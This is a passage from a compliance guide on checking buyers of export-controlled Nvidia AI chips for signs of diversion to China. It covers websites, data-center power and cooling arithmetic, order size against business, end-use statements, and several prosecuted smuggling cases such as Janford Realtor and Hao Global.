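The suspension of the affiliates rule matters less for AI chips than for most goods. A Singaporean subsidiary of a listed company in Shenzhen already needs a licence for controlled chips under the headquarters rule, whether or not its parent is listed. The affiliates rule would extend the licence requirement to buyers with a listed owner outside China and the other D:5 countries, and to buyers in which several listed investors together hold a majority but none is the parent. A seller with deliveries due after 10 January has good reason to ask for exact ownership percentages now.

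### Websites and their language versions

A thin website, one of BIS's red flags, is weak evidence that a company is a front, because a young company may find all its customers through personal contacts. A polished website is also weak evidence that a company is legitimate, since anyone can have one made in a day. The Georgia company in the English case called itself a "leading Distributor" on its website, according to CRN. Claims that outsiders can confirm are more useful, such as a named data center, a customer willing to take a call, or engineers with a traceable work history.

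The seller can also easily check the site's age. Domain records usually show when the web address was first registered, and the Internet Archive keeps old copies of many pages. A cloud company that claims to have served customers since 2018 should have left some trace online from its early years. If the archived pages advertise a different business, such as kitchen fittings, the seller has found a change that a current register extract may omit.

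Another of BIS's red flags is a company website that differs between languages, which can show whom the company expects to deal with. The English pages might describe a Singaporean cloud provider, while the Chinese pages name a head office in Shenzhen or offer servers for delivery to mainland China. The seller should compare the company's name, head office, telephone numbers, management and services in each version, and machine translation is good enough for this. Websites hosted in mainland China also normally carry a government registration number at the foot of the page, which the seller can look up in the official database to see who registered the site.

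Many differences between versions of a company's website have ordinary causes. Companies forget to update translations, and a business may sell different services in different countries. A missing news page means little, but the seller should ask why two versions give different locations for the company's headquarters, because the location can determine whether the sale needs a licence.

### The Janford Realtor case

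Despite its name, Janford Realtor, LLC, of Tampa, Florida, never took part in a property transaction, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that four people used the company between September 2023 and November 2025 to buy Nvidia chips and export them without a licence to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

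The indictment describes four exports. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s, the model before the H100, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and, separately, 50 H200s.

Prosecutors say Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled Janford. Ho, Li and a third defendant, Jing Chen, allegedly found customers in China and placed orders through Janford and another American company, according to *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025). Some of the chips allegedly came from the fourth defendant, Brian Raymond, whose electronics company in Alabama was a licensed seller of Nvidia products. Janford paid nearly $2 million to a company Raymond owned, according to techyes' *Nvidia china smuggling ai chips h200*.

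The Justice Department also alleges that the group received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. FOX 13's local television report, *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, describes a similar sum as the men's earnings from the scheme. According to the department, the transfers funded the scheme, so the figure should not be read as profit.

Officers arrested all four men on 19 November 2025. Each faces charges of conspiracy, export violations, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, and Ho and Raymond face further money-laundering counts. Each export violation carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* still presented the account of Janford as an allegation. It mentioned guilty pleas and judgments across five chip prosecutions, but attributed none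 of them to the Janford defendants.

A register search would have shown the plainest warning sign, the company's name, which suggested a property firm. Such a firm has no obvious use for hundreds of AI chips, and the US attorney, Gregory Kehoe, called the combination "a round peg in a square hole". FOX 13 reports that Ho tried to change the name to "Janford AI Solutions Realty" in May 2025, perhaps because it had become a problem for the buyers. If the request reached the public file, a later search would have shown that the company tried to add "AI" to its name months after it allegedly began exporting chips.

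The people on the register would have raised less suspicion. According to techyes, Ho was Janford's registered agent and Li was a manager, so the two alleged owners appeared under their own names. Neither role proves ownership, but a seller that asked who owned Janford could have received a true answer and found no Chinese parent company, and Janford would have passed BIS's check for an ultimate parent in China.

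A seller had to look beyond the register to check other facts. FOX 13 describes Janford's address, in a Tampa office building, as phony. A register extract can supply an address, but someone has to call or visit to learn whether a business works there. Florida also licenses property brokers and publishes the licences, so a seller could have looked for Janford's licence and asked about its recent sales.

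These checks help only if the person making them wants to know the answer. Prosecutors accuse Raymond, a supplier, of being part of the conspiracy, and a supplier who knows where the chips are going has no reason to check the company register. The companies that supply the supplier, and the banks that handle the wire transfers, may then still be able to catch the order.

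## Checking whether the company could run the chips

A front company can produce proper company records with a few filings, but a buyer that plans to use AI servers also needs a building that can power and cool them. BIS treats it as a red flag when a data center does not or cannot confirm that it has enough power and cooling. A seller can often check this before asking anyone, by multiplying the number of servers by the manufacturer's power figure for each server and comparing the total with what the buyer's site could plausibly supply.

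### What an AI server needs

An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), according to Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*. That is about as much as four electric kettles, but the server runs at or near full power the whole time it is doing AI work. Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat, and the cooling system has to supply each server with about 45 cubic metres of air a minute. The fans are loud enough that people working nearby need hearing protection.

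Each server weighs 130 kg. Nvidia's *White Space Infrastructure* lists the weight of a rack holding four servers as about 680 kg, including the cabinet. The floor and the route from the loading dock have to bear that weight. Technicians need a special lift to put the servers into the racks.

Servers that work together also need a very fast internal network. Nvidia limits each cable in that network to 50 metres, so the racks have to stand close together. A buyer that describes one large cluster spread over several small offices has not accounted for this limit.

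Installing a cluster takes facilities staff, network engineers, security staff and the people who will use it. Someone then has to replace parts that fail. Lenovo, which sells a later Nvidia system, recommends that customers who want next-day repairs keep spares on site equal to 2 percent of their order.

### Power for 500 H100 servers

Suppose a buyer orders 500 eight-chip H100 servers, or 4,000 chips.

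| What needs power | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 500 × 10.2 kW | 5.1 MW |
| Network switches, storage and management computers | 5.1 MW ÷ 0.9 | 5.7 MW |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 5.7 MW × 1.1 to 1.2 | 6.2 to 6.8 MW |

The 0.9 comes from Nvidia's plan for a 127-server cluster, where the servers account for about 90 percent of the peak load. The last multiplier is the site's power usage effectiveness, its total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. A ratio of 1.1 to 1.2 is good for a modern building. At 1.5, which is common in older buildings, the same order would need about 8.5 MW.

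The servers would fill 125 racks weighing about 85 tonnes, and the network and storage equipment would need about 30 more.

An ordinary building cannot supply nearly this much power. Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications* rate a 60-amp, three-phase, 415-volt circuit at 32.7 kW, enough for three servers. On the same basis, a small office with a 100-amp supply could run five servers, and a small warehouse with a 400-amp supply could run 21. These figures assume that nothing else in the building, including the air conditioning, uses any power. The 500 servers would need about 30 times the warehouse's supply. If the buyer gives the warehouse as the installation address, the servers must be going somewhere else, though there may be an innocent reason.

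Calculating the power needed is much less useful for checking a small order. Sixteen servers need about 0.2 MW, which many colocation buildings and some university computer rooms can spare. The seller then has to rely on documents showing that the buyer has space in one of them.

When a buyer quotes a power figure, the seller should ask how much of it is usable. Data centers install spare circuits to keep the servers running if a circuit fails, so adding up the capacity of every circuit overstates how much power the servers can use.

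### Power for rack-scale systems

Nvidia also sells complete racks in which 72 chips work as one machine. The latest is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia says is in full production. These racks draw far more power than a rack of H100 servers, so a seller should not reuse the 10 kW figure for newer equipment.

| System | AI chips per rack | Power per rack | Cooling | AI chips in 10 MW of full racks |
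|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four H100 servers | 32 | 40.8 kW | Air | 7,840 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | About 120 kW | Liquid and air | 5,976 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 135 kW, with peaks up to 155 kW | About 90 percent liquid | 5,328 |
| Eight Rubin servers with eight chips each | 64 | About 225 kW | Liquid | 2,816 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Up to 227 kW | Liquid | 3,168 |

The GB200 figure is from Nvidia (2025) and the GB300 figures are from Lenovo. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives the power of the eight-chip Rubin servers, and Nvidia gives 227 kW as the Vera Rubin rack's maximum design power.

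A buyer that orders 16 Vera Rubin racks gets 1,152 chips. At maximum power, the racks alone draw 3.6 MW. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allow 5 MW for a complete installation of this size. A single rack would overload the 400-amp warehouse supply.

At Supermicro's ratio, 4,000 Rubin chips would need 56 racks and about 17.5 MW, well over twice the power needed for the same number of H100s. Nvidia's own plan fits 40,000 chips into 100 MW, or 4,000 into 10 MW, by using software to share power between racks, which rarely all peak at once. An honest buyer could therefore quote either 10 MW or 17.5 MW for 4,000 chips, so the seller should ask what power limit the site's engineers designed for.

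Inadequate cooling can rule out a site that has plenty of power. Most of the heat from these racks goes into liquid, so the building needs pipes, pumps, heat exchangers and usually outdoor cooling equipment. A hall built for air-cooled servers has to be converted first. The buyer's engineers should know who is doing that work and how warm the coolant supplied by the site will be.

### Records that a working data center leaves

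A buyer with somewhere to run the servers should be able to produce several of these records. The seller can find some of them without the buyer's help.

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Colocation contract | The tenant, the address, the power reserved and the start date | The buyer supplies the copy |
| Utility agreement or recent bill | How much power the site can draw, and from when | The account may be in the landlord's name |
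| Building and environmental permits | Electrical work, cooling plant and backup generators | Some places do not publish them |
| Network registrations | The company's internet addresses and sometimes the buildings where it connects | They are cheap to get, and a tenant may use the operator's |
| Job advertisements | The skills the company needs and where | Anyone can post one |
| Named engineers | Relevant experience and knowledge of the project | They may work for a contractor |

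An application for power is much weaker evidence than a connection, because some developers request power for data centers they may never build. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special electricity tariffs for very large users and other measures meant to weed out such projects. A signed agreement with a paid deposit is better evidence than an application, and a bill for power already used at the site is better still.

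Permits help most when the seller compares the quantities they list with the order. Nvidia wants battery and generator backup behind all power feeds, and large diesel generators often need an environmental permit. Permits for four 2 MW generators would fit an order for 500 H100 servers, but a permit for one 200 kW generator would not.

The seller can look up a company's network registrations in the public databases of the regional internet registries, which assign blocks of IP addresses and the numbers that identify separate networks. PeeringDB, a directory that network operators maintain themselves, often lists the buildings where a network connects to others. A cloud company that claims three years of service but registered its first network last month should explain how it reached its customers before then. One acceptable explanation is that it used its landlord's connection.

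Staff are easier to judge in conversation than on paper. The seller can ask for a short call between one of its engineers and the buyer's engineer who will run the cluster. The buyer's engineer should be able to describe the rack layout, the network design and what happens when a server fails at night. A front could hire a capable consultant for the call, so the seller should also ask how long the buyer's engineer has worked on the project and check the answer against that person's work history.

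### Getting confirmation from the data center

BIS advises sellers to request a written attestation from the data center, covering whether the end user may operate there and whether the site can run the type of server on order. "Type" leaves a gap, because an operator with room for ten H100 servers could truthfully sign for an order of 500. The seller should therefore ask the operator to confirm more than BIS suggests:

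- the end user's full legal name and its right to install equipment at the site
- the street address, and the hall or floor
- the model and number of servers that the end user's space can run, and how it will cool them
- the power reserved for the end user, how much its existing equipment already uses, and when the rest will be available
- the name, job title and direct contact details of the person signing

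The figure for power already in use matters because a buyer can show the same contract to several suppliers. A 1 MW contract might cover one order of 80 H100 servers, but it cannot cover four.

The attestation will usually come through the buyer, so the seller should confirm it with the operator. The seller should find the operator's telephone number independently, for example on the operator's own website, and ask to speak to the person who signed. Operators often refuse to discuss their customers with strangers, but the buyer can give the operator written permission to answer. A buyer that wants the servers has little reason to withhold that permission.

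The operator needs checking too, since a front could invent an operator or control a real one. The register checks in the previous section also work for operators. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for the GB200 recommends sites that meet the Uptime Institute's Tier 3 standard or an equivalent. Tier 3 requires that staff can maintain the equipment without shutting it down. The institute publishes a list of sites it has certified. A listing is good evidence that a site exists, but many capable data centers never apply for certification.

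If the buyer owns the data center, the attestation is only the buyer's own word. The utility's records and BIS's advice to visit the site or use an independent certified auditor then matter more. Before the sale, a visitor can check the power, cooling and empty racks. Later visits to check that the servers arrived and stayed come under delivery and installation.

An operator may also know who owns its tenant, because the November 2026 rule requires data centers to check their customers' ownership too. A seller can ask the operator what it found and whether the tenant gave them both the same ownership chart.

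### Why sites above 10 megawatts draw extra scrutiny

BIS asks companies to find out whether a data center can run more than 10 MW of AI servers. It says sites at or above this size merit more scrutiny because they could give companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern enough chips to train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The wording suggests that the 10 MW is for the servers alone. If so, it is enough for about 980 eight-chip H100 servers or 44 Vera Rubin racks. If it also has to cover networking and cooling, it is enough for about 730 to 800 H100 servers.

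A buyer with too little electrical power for its order is probably sending the chips elsewhere. A very large site raises a different concern, because the buyer may well install every chip there, and the seller mainly needs to find out who will use them.

The threshold applies to the data center, so a 40 MW colocation building exceeds it even if the buyer rents only 200 kW there. A seller can learn little about that buyer from the building's size. The seller should record both power capacities and direct most of its questions to the party that controls the larger one.

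Smaller sites can also matter because the November rule limits computing power for Chinese customers. Nvidia lists a Rubin chip at 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 140,000. One Vera Rubin rack has a TPP of about 10 million, which is under the limit of 12 million. Two racks exceed the limit but draw less than half a megawatt. Because linked sites count together, the seller should ask about the operator's other data centers.

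### Honest reasons for having no data center

A buyer may have no working data center because it is still building one. Companies often order chips early, since chips and grid connections can take a long time to arrive. The buyer should have a building permit, a signed construction contract and a date from the utility for switching on the power. The seller should compare that date with the delivery date. If the servers would arrive in March and the power in November, the buyer needs to say where it will keep the servers for those eight months. It could name a secure storage site or accept delivery in stages as each hall opens. The buyer would find it harder to explain why it insists on immediate delivery of the whole order.

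Many young cloud companies lease data centre space instead of building their own, as Megaspeed did. The colocation contract and the operator's attestation should support a buyer's claim that it leases space. If the buyer leases from another tenant, the seller needs both leases and the operator's consent to the sublease. Without that consent, the buyer may have no right to install anything.

A company with five employees can also run a large cluster by paying others to do the work. Supermicro, for example, handles projects from the site survey to commissioning and then provides support. The buyer should have a service contract that identifies the contractor, the site and the work, and the seller can call the contractor to confirm it. Someone at the buyer still has to choose the equipment and decide what to use it for, so outsourcing does not account for a buyer where nobody can explain those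 choices.

### When the capacity is real

A buyer can have a real data center and still divert the chips. It might lease space for 80 servers, install 40 and send the other 40 to China. The contract, the power figures and the operator's attestation would be accurate on the day of the sale. The seller would find the shortage only by counting the servers after delivery.

The operator usually cannot tell who is using the servers either. It can see a tenant's racks and measure their power use, but the tenant's customers connect over the internet. A data hall in Johor can have every chip in place and running at full load while a company in Shenzhen uses all of them.

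## Comparing the order with the company's business

A buyer with room for the servers also needs a use for them and the money to pay for them. One server with eight B200 chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, more than many small companies earn in a year. An order for dozens should therefore be consistent with the buyer's accounts, funding or customer contracts. BIS tells sellers to check whether it is, but gives no ratio at which an order becomes too large.

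### What to compare the order with

The seller can start by comparing the size of the order with the buyer's revenue. Many European countries require even small companies to file accounts. Private American companies don't publish theirs, so the seller has to ask for audited accounts or a tax return.

For a young company, funding is more informative than revenue, because investors and lenders provide money for equipment the company can't yet afford from its sales. The seller should ask who provided the money, when, and how much has reached the company's bank account, since announcements often include sums that investors will pay only later. Paid-up capital is easier to find but, as the register checks showed, is a poor measure of a company's wealth.

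Staff numbers help a seller judge an order if the seller also asks what the staff do. Six engineers with a maintenance contractor could run a large cluster, but six letting agents probably could not.

The seller can check its own sales records for past purchases, but these omit whatever the customer bought elsewhere. A customer may also spread one large order over several distributors, so that each sees only a modest order. The server maker is better placed to add up the orders because it supplies many distributors.

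### A worked example

Suppose a web-hosting company in Prague, founded in 2023, orders 60 eight-chip B200 servers at $400,000 each. The order is worth $24 million.

| Measure | The company's figure | The order compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $1.2 million | 20 times |
| Paid-up capital | $50,000 | 480 times |
| Declared funding | $3 million | 8 times |
| Staff | 6 people | $4 million each |
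| Past AI server purchases | 2 servers for $600,000 | 30 times the number, 40 times the value |

An order that is very large relative to the buyer's revenue can point to a front company, but some honest cloud companies fit the same pattern. CoreWeave had revenue of about $16 million in 2022, and in August 2023 it announced a $2.3 billion loan secured on its chips, more than 140 times that revenue. The larger the order is relative to revenue, the more the buyer has to explain to the seller.

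The Prague company might explain that it raised another $10 million in September, and that a Danish drug company has signed a three-year contract to rent 45 of the 60 servers. At $3 per chip per hour, that contract is worth about $9.5 million a year, or $28.4 million in total. Because of this contract, a bank has agreed to lend $16.8 million, 70 percent of the purchase price. The company will pay the other $7.2 million from its new funding and keep the remaining $2.8 million for space, power and wages until the rent comes in.

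The order now comes to about 90 percent of the new money available, instead of eight times the declared funding. The figures for revenue, staff and past purchases haven't changed, but they describe the old hosting business, and the servers are for a new business.

The seller still has to confirm the explanation. The September investors should appear in the company's share records, and the bank can confirm the loan if the buyer gives permission. The seller should call the drug company on a number it has looked up independently.

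If one large customer's contract pays for most of a project, the seller should also compare that contract with the customer's business. A drug company with a big research department could use 360 chips, while a consultancy formed last spring would need to explain why it wanted them. The seller should also check who owns this customer (often called an anchor customer). If it had a Chinese parent, the sale would need a licence, because the 45 servers have a total processing performance of about 13 million, just over the November rule's limit of 12 million.

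### Purchases before and after October 2022

The first two flags on BIS's 2025 list are that a company bought no controlled AI chips before October 2022, or has bought far more since. Few companies had much chance to buy such chips before then. Nvidia launched its first chip above the thresholds, the A100, in May 2020, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off much of the present demand, in November 2022. Most companies founded during the boom that followed could not have bought any before the cutoff, and many older ones rented computing power from a large cloud provider.

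The first flag is even broader if read literally, because BIS refers to customers that never "received exports" of the chips. That would include an American company that bought its A100s from an American dealer. A seller can sensibly treat domestic purchases the same way as exports when applying this flag.

The seller can ask how the company got its computing power before this order. A real AI company that used to rent chips will have months of cloud bills, and the seller can compare their size with the new order. A front company that claims the same history would have to forge the bills or explain why it has none.

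How sharply a customer's purchases have risen depends partly on whether the seller counts machines or computing power. A university that bought four eight-chip A100 servers in 2021 and now wants 40 B200 servers is asking for ten times as many machines but about 72 times the computing power. That may be normal for a growing research group. The seller can compare the rise with orders from similar customers and ask what else has grown, such as the number of researchers or the size of the computer room. A sudden rise soon after a change of owner deserves more attention than a steady rise over four years.

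### Buyers in the wrong trade

Some companies have no evident use for even a few AI chips. BIS's examples of unlikely final recipients include freight forwarders, logistics companies and retailers outside electronics. Such companies can still take part in a legitimate sale. A forwarder may transport the chips, and a bank may buy servers to detect fraud or to lease to a customer. The seller should be concerned when the documents list the forwarder or bank as the final recipient of hundreds of chips and nobody can describe the project. Janford Realtor, the Florida company with a property firm's name, is the clearest alleged case of a buyer in an unrelated business.

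A buyer whose business fits the order may still know little about the product. The seller can ask what work the servers will do, how the buyer will network them, and why it chose this chip over a cheaper one. A purchasing manager may not know the answers, so the seller should ask to speak to whoever chose the equipment.

A baseboard is a circuit board that typically holds eight AI chips. It can't run until someone builds it into a server with processors, memory, power supplies and cooling, so a company that orders baseboards should be able to name the server design and the company that will assemble the servers.

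### Payment in advance

It is unusual for a buyer to offer the full price upfront before the supplier asks for it. Paying early on request is less strange, because suppliers often ask new customers for a deposit and may ask for the full price when chips are scarce. A company that plans to run the servers usually wants to hold some money back until they have arrived and passed their tests. A front with a customer waiting in China, where smuggled servers sell at a large markup, has more reason to get the servers quickly than to negotiate better terms.

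Advance payment can also remove a check on the buyer. Credit departments study a customer's accounts because the customer might not pay. If the customer pays in advance, they have no reason to look, and the sale may go through without anyone comparing the order with the buyer's revenue. The seller's export staff should ask for the accounts whatever the payment terms.

### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

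Operation Gatekeeper is a US investigation into a network that bought Nvidia chips in the United States and sent them to China. One of the network's buyers was Hao Global, which Alan Hao Hsu founded in November 2014 in Sugar Land, near Houston. Covering Katy News, a local outlet, reports that the company was inactive until October 2024, when it began buying AI chips.

Over the next eight months, Hao Global agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). That is enough for 879 eight-chip servers. The company gave vacant office suites as its address, and KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, as saying the company had "virtually no assets or resources".

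The supplier was Lenovo, according to The Wire China, a magazine that examined the court papers. Hsu first bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million and told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was American. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In January 2025 he ordered 300 more baseboards, carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, for $55.6 million. He named an AI company in Thailand as the end user, but the real buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. BIS agents detained the first 32 of these baseboards in Atlanta that February.

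Reports of the case often give only the $160.8 million total, which is the value of everything Hao Global agreed to buy. The company paid $53 million, according to Covering Katy News, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China.

Hao Global would have passed BIS's check on incorporation dates, because it was nearly eight years old when the controls began. Comparing its orders with its business would have revealed far more. The company had done no trade in ten years when it made a first purchase of $10.8 million, and about three months later it placed an order five times as large. It also had no evident means of building baseboards into servers. Its deposit of $1.5 million on the second order, less than 3 percent of the price, would not have stood out.

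Hsu's cover story was that he would resell the chips to lawful customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China, Trump's DOJ*. This partly answers the objection about size, since a reseller doesn't need a data center or enough capital to keep the chips. But the seller could still have asked why a Thai AI company would buy $55.6 million of hardware through a dormant company in Texas instead of from Lenovo or a dealer in Thailand.

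Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork. The magazine found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the scheme, though Erich Grunewald asked in the same article whether the company should have checked more carefully. BIS had not yet published its red flags for AI chips when Lenovo took these two orders, but its general list of red flags already included customers with little or no business background.

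Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu agreed to cooperate, and the court originally scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty to related conspiracy charges. After President Trump allowed some H200 sales to China, the judge, Kenneth Hoyt, ordered prosecutors to hand over White House communications about that policy and indicated that refusal would justify dismissing the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). He withdrew the demand and delayed the trial on 15 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Houston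 prosecutors say the chips were relabelled at Gong's direction, an account that EconoTimes still described as an allegation on 1 December.

### Earthmade Computer

Federal officers arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in City of Industry, California, on 1 October 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) accuses him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export laws, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors have not yet proved any of these charges in court.

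*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes further allegations in the indictment. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers through Earthmade and sent them to China via Malaysia and Singapore, using documents that named permissible end users. In one alleged transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and arranged to send them to Kuala Lumpur. Another member of the alleged conspiracy later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone to a buyer in China.

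Unlike Hao Global, Earthmade had a visible business selling servers. Kovar found a wide range of Supermicro-based servers and several Nvidia products on Earthmade's website. An order for 27 servers at about $280,000 each would not be surprising from a server dealer, and a dealer could probably answer technical questions about them.

A reseller's order depends on what its customers want, so its revenue and staff are a poor guide to how many servers it should be buying. Diverted sales also add to a reseller's revenue, which makes later orders look more normal. Prosecutors say Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, or roughly $17.6 million a month. The 27 servers are worth about two weeks of those payments.

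A supplier can partly correct for this by using accounts from before the reseller's first large AI order and asking which customers produced the growth since. If they were two shipping companies, they would be in the wrong trade. Staff numbers may also help, because diverted sales increase revenue without necessarily adding employees. Kovar's call to Earthmade reached a recorded message for "Greg", but the call came after the owner's arrest, so it is weak evidence of how many people worked there.

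Many cases may fall between a dormant company and an established server dealer. Grunewald told The Wire China that some smugglers may run a legitimate trading company in another line of business and then discover how profitable reselling AI chips is. The supplier could notice the change in business even if the company had enough revenue to make the order look affordable.

Order size is least useful for judging a dealer that already sells AI hardware in quantity, because large orders would be normal for such a business. Brian Raymond, the licensed Nvidia seller whom prosecutors accuse in the Janford case, described his company on LinkedIn as a certified Nvidia cloud partner, according to Fortune (2025). BIS suggests asking a reseller for the name and address of the customer it will sell to. The seller can then compare the order with that customer's revenue, funding, staff and past purchases.

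## Reading the end-use statement

An end-use statement is a signed document in which the buyer states who it is, who will use the servers, where and for what, and promises not to pass them on unlawfully. BIS advises sellers to ask for one before doing business with any customer, American or foreign. A front can fill in the form as easily as an honest buyer can, so the seller should look for answers that someone outside the buyer's company can confirm.

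### What the statement should contain

In its 2025 guidance for AI chips, BIS suggests asking for:

- the customer's full name, address, contact details, website and line of business
- each party's role as purchaser, intermediate consignee (such as a freight forwarder that handles the goods on the way), ultimate consignee or end user
- the end user's name and address, if the customer is not the end user
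- the items and their ECCNs
- the delivery address and the installation address
- the location of the headquarters of the customer and the end user, or of their ultimate parents
- what the customer will do with the items, such as use them, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power
- the next buyer's name and address, if the customer will resell them
- an undertaking to comply with the EAR and to pass the same requirements on to later buyers
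- the name, title, telephone number, email address and signature of the person certifying all this, with the date

BIS also wants the customer to certify that the chips will not go to restricted military-intelligence users or weapons programmes. Sellers with their own forms can keep them and add what is missing.

A seller can usefully add three details that BIS leaves out: the number of servers, the data center operator's name, and the name of whoever is paying. The number matters because a statement that lists only "H100 servers" could cover an order for four or 400.

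A distributor that buys for stock may not have a customer yet, so its statement can't name an end user. The seller can ask for a second statement, signed by the end user, before the distributor releases the servers.

### A vague statement and a specific one

Suppose two companies in Lisbon each order 40 eight-chip H100 servers and send the seller a signed statement. Both statements are invented.

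| Entry | Vague statement | Specific statement | What the seller can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | "AI Solutions Group, Lisbon" | Registered name and number, street address, website | The number leads to a register entry. A group name may not belong to any one company |
| Other parties | "Logistics partners" | One named freight forwarder | The forwarder can confirm the booking and destination. Nobody can call an unnamed partner |
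| Items | "GPU servers" | 40 servers, with the model number and ECCN | The model and quantity should match the order. "GPU servers" matches almost any order |
| Delivery | "To be advised" | The loading dock of a named data center in Sintra | The operator can confirm that it expects the crates. Without an address there is nothing to check |
| Installation | "Our data center" | Hall 2 of the same building, ten racks, 500 kW reserved | The operator can confirm the space and power. "Our data center" could be any building |
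| Headquarters | "Europe" | Customer in Lisbon, ultimate parent in Rotterdam, with both addresses | Registers and audited accounts should show the same parent. "Europe" identifies no parent |
| Use | "AI research" | Renting 24 servers to a hospital group and 16 to a translation company, both named, from 1 March | Both customers can confirm their contracts. "AI research" gives the seller nobody to ask |
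| Resale | "No resale to prohibited countries" | No resale, and notice to the seller before any server moves | A later visit can show whether the servers are still there. The vague promise allows a sale to a middleman elsewhere |
| Compliance | "We follow all applicable laws" | The customer will follow the EAR and put the same terms in its rental contracts | The seller can read those contracts. "Applicable" leaves open whether the buyer accepts that US rules apply |
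| Signatory | "Sales Department", with a webmail address | The managing director, with a direct number, company email address and date | The register should list the director, and the company's main number should reach her. A department can't confirm a signature |

The seller can also check the specific answers against each other. Forty servers at 10.2 kW each need 408 kW, or about 450 kW with networking and storage, so 500 kW is enough. Ten racks of four hold 40 servers, and the two rental contracts also add up to 40.

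A false end-use statement is easier to expose when it is specific. A vague answer such as "AI research" would be true even if a laboratory in Shenzhen did the research. A front company that names a data center, a forwarder and two customers would need all of them to support its story if someone called to check.

### Testing weak answers

A buyer that writes only "AI research" or "cloud services" may just have filled in the form quickly. The seller should ask where the servers will run, who will use them first and when they will start. If the buyer can't name a site, the seller doesn't know where the servers are going. A genuine cloud company may have promised its customers confidentiality or may not have signed any yet, but it can still name the site, show how much of the capacity it has already rented out, and give any customers' names to the seller's compliance staff under a confidentiality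 agreement.

The seller should phone the signatory on a number from the company's register entry, an old invoice or the building's reception, because a front company controls the numbers it puts on the form. The signatory should be able to say how many servers the company has ordered and where they will go. If a five-person company has no switchboard, a video call with a registered director is a reasonable substitute.

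Some statements name a real and respectable end user that knows nothing about the order. Calling that organisation can reveal this, but only if the caller reaches the right person. A receptionist at a large university won't know about a server purchase, and even the computing department may not if one laboratory is paying from its own grant. The seller should ask the buyer who runs the project, check in the university's directory that this person works there, and get written confirmation from the university.

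The buyer's answers may also change under questioning. Data centers open late and customers cancel, so an honest buyer may have to correct its statement, usually with a letter from the operator or a new contract to explain why. It is more worrying if the buyer names a new end user soon after the seller fails to verify the old one. The seller should keep a dated copy of every version and compare each one with the buyer's earlier orders. It can also ask the buyer's engineer and finance director the same question separately.

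### The extra attestation for cloud providers

A provider of infrastructure as a service can describe its own company accurately and still rent every chip to customers in China. BIS therefore suggests that the provider attest that it is not letting companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country use the chips to train AI models.

The attestation's wording is narrower than the related red flag, which applies whatever the Chinese users do with the chips. A provider could truthfully sign the attestation while renting hundreds of chips to a Beijing company that only runs models that are already trained.

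Neither text fits the November 2026 limit on remote access, which depends on the amount of computing power and also counts customers with a Chinese parent company. The 40 servers in Lisbon have a total processing performance of about 5.1 million, under the limit of 12 million. But if the data center already provided 438 H100s to such customers and also rented them the new servers, the total would exceed the limit. The seller should ask how much computing power the whole site provides to these customers and how much it plans to provide.

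When the buyer is a cloud provider, the accuracy of its end-use statement depends on how well it knows its own customers. An email address and a payment card reveal little about a customer's parent company. The seller can ask whether the provider collects registration documents and ownership charts, including from customers that resell the computing power. The provider will take on new customers after it signs, so the statement should require it to report changes.

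Some honest providers will refuse to say that they have no Chinese customers, because they have some and stay below the limit. A provider that discloses these customers and gives the amounts is more useful to the seller than one that signs a blanket denial without checking.

### The Zheng, Kelly and English case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiracy. Prosecutors allege that they planned to smuggle servers to China by ordering them in the names of companies in Thailand. The charges are in criminal complaints, which come before an indictment, and remain allegations.

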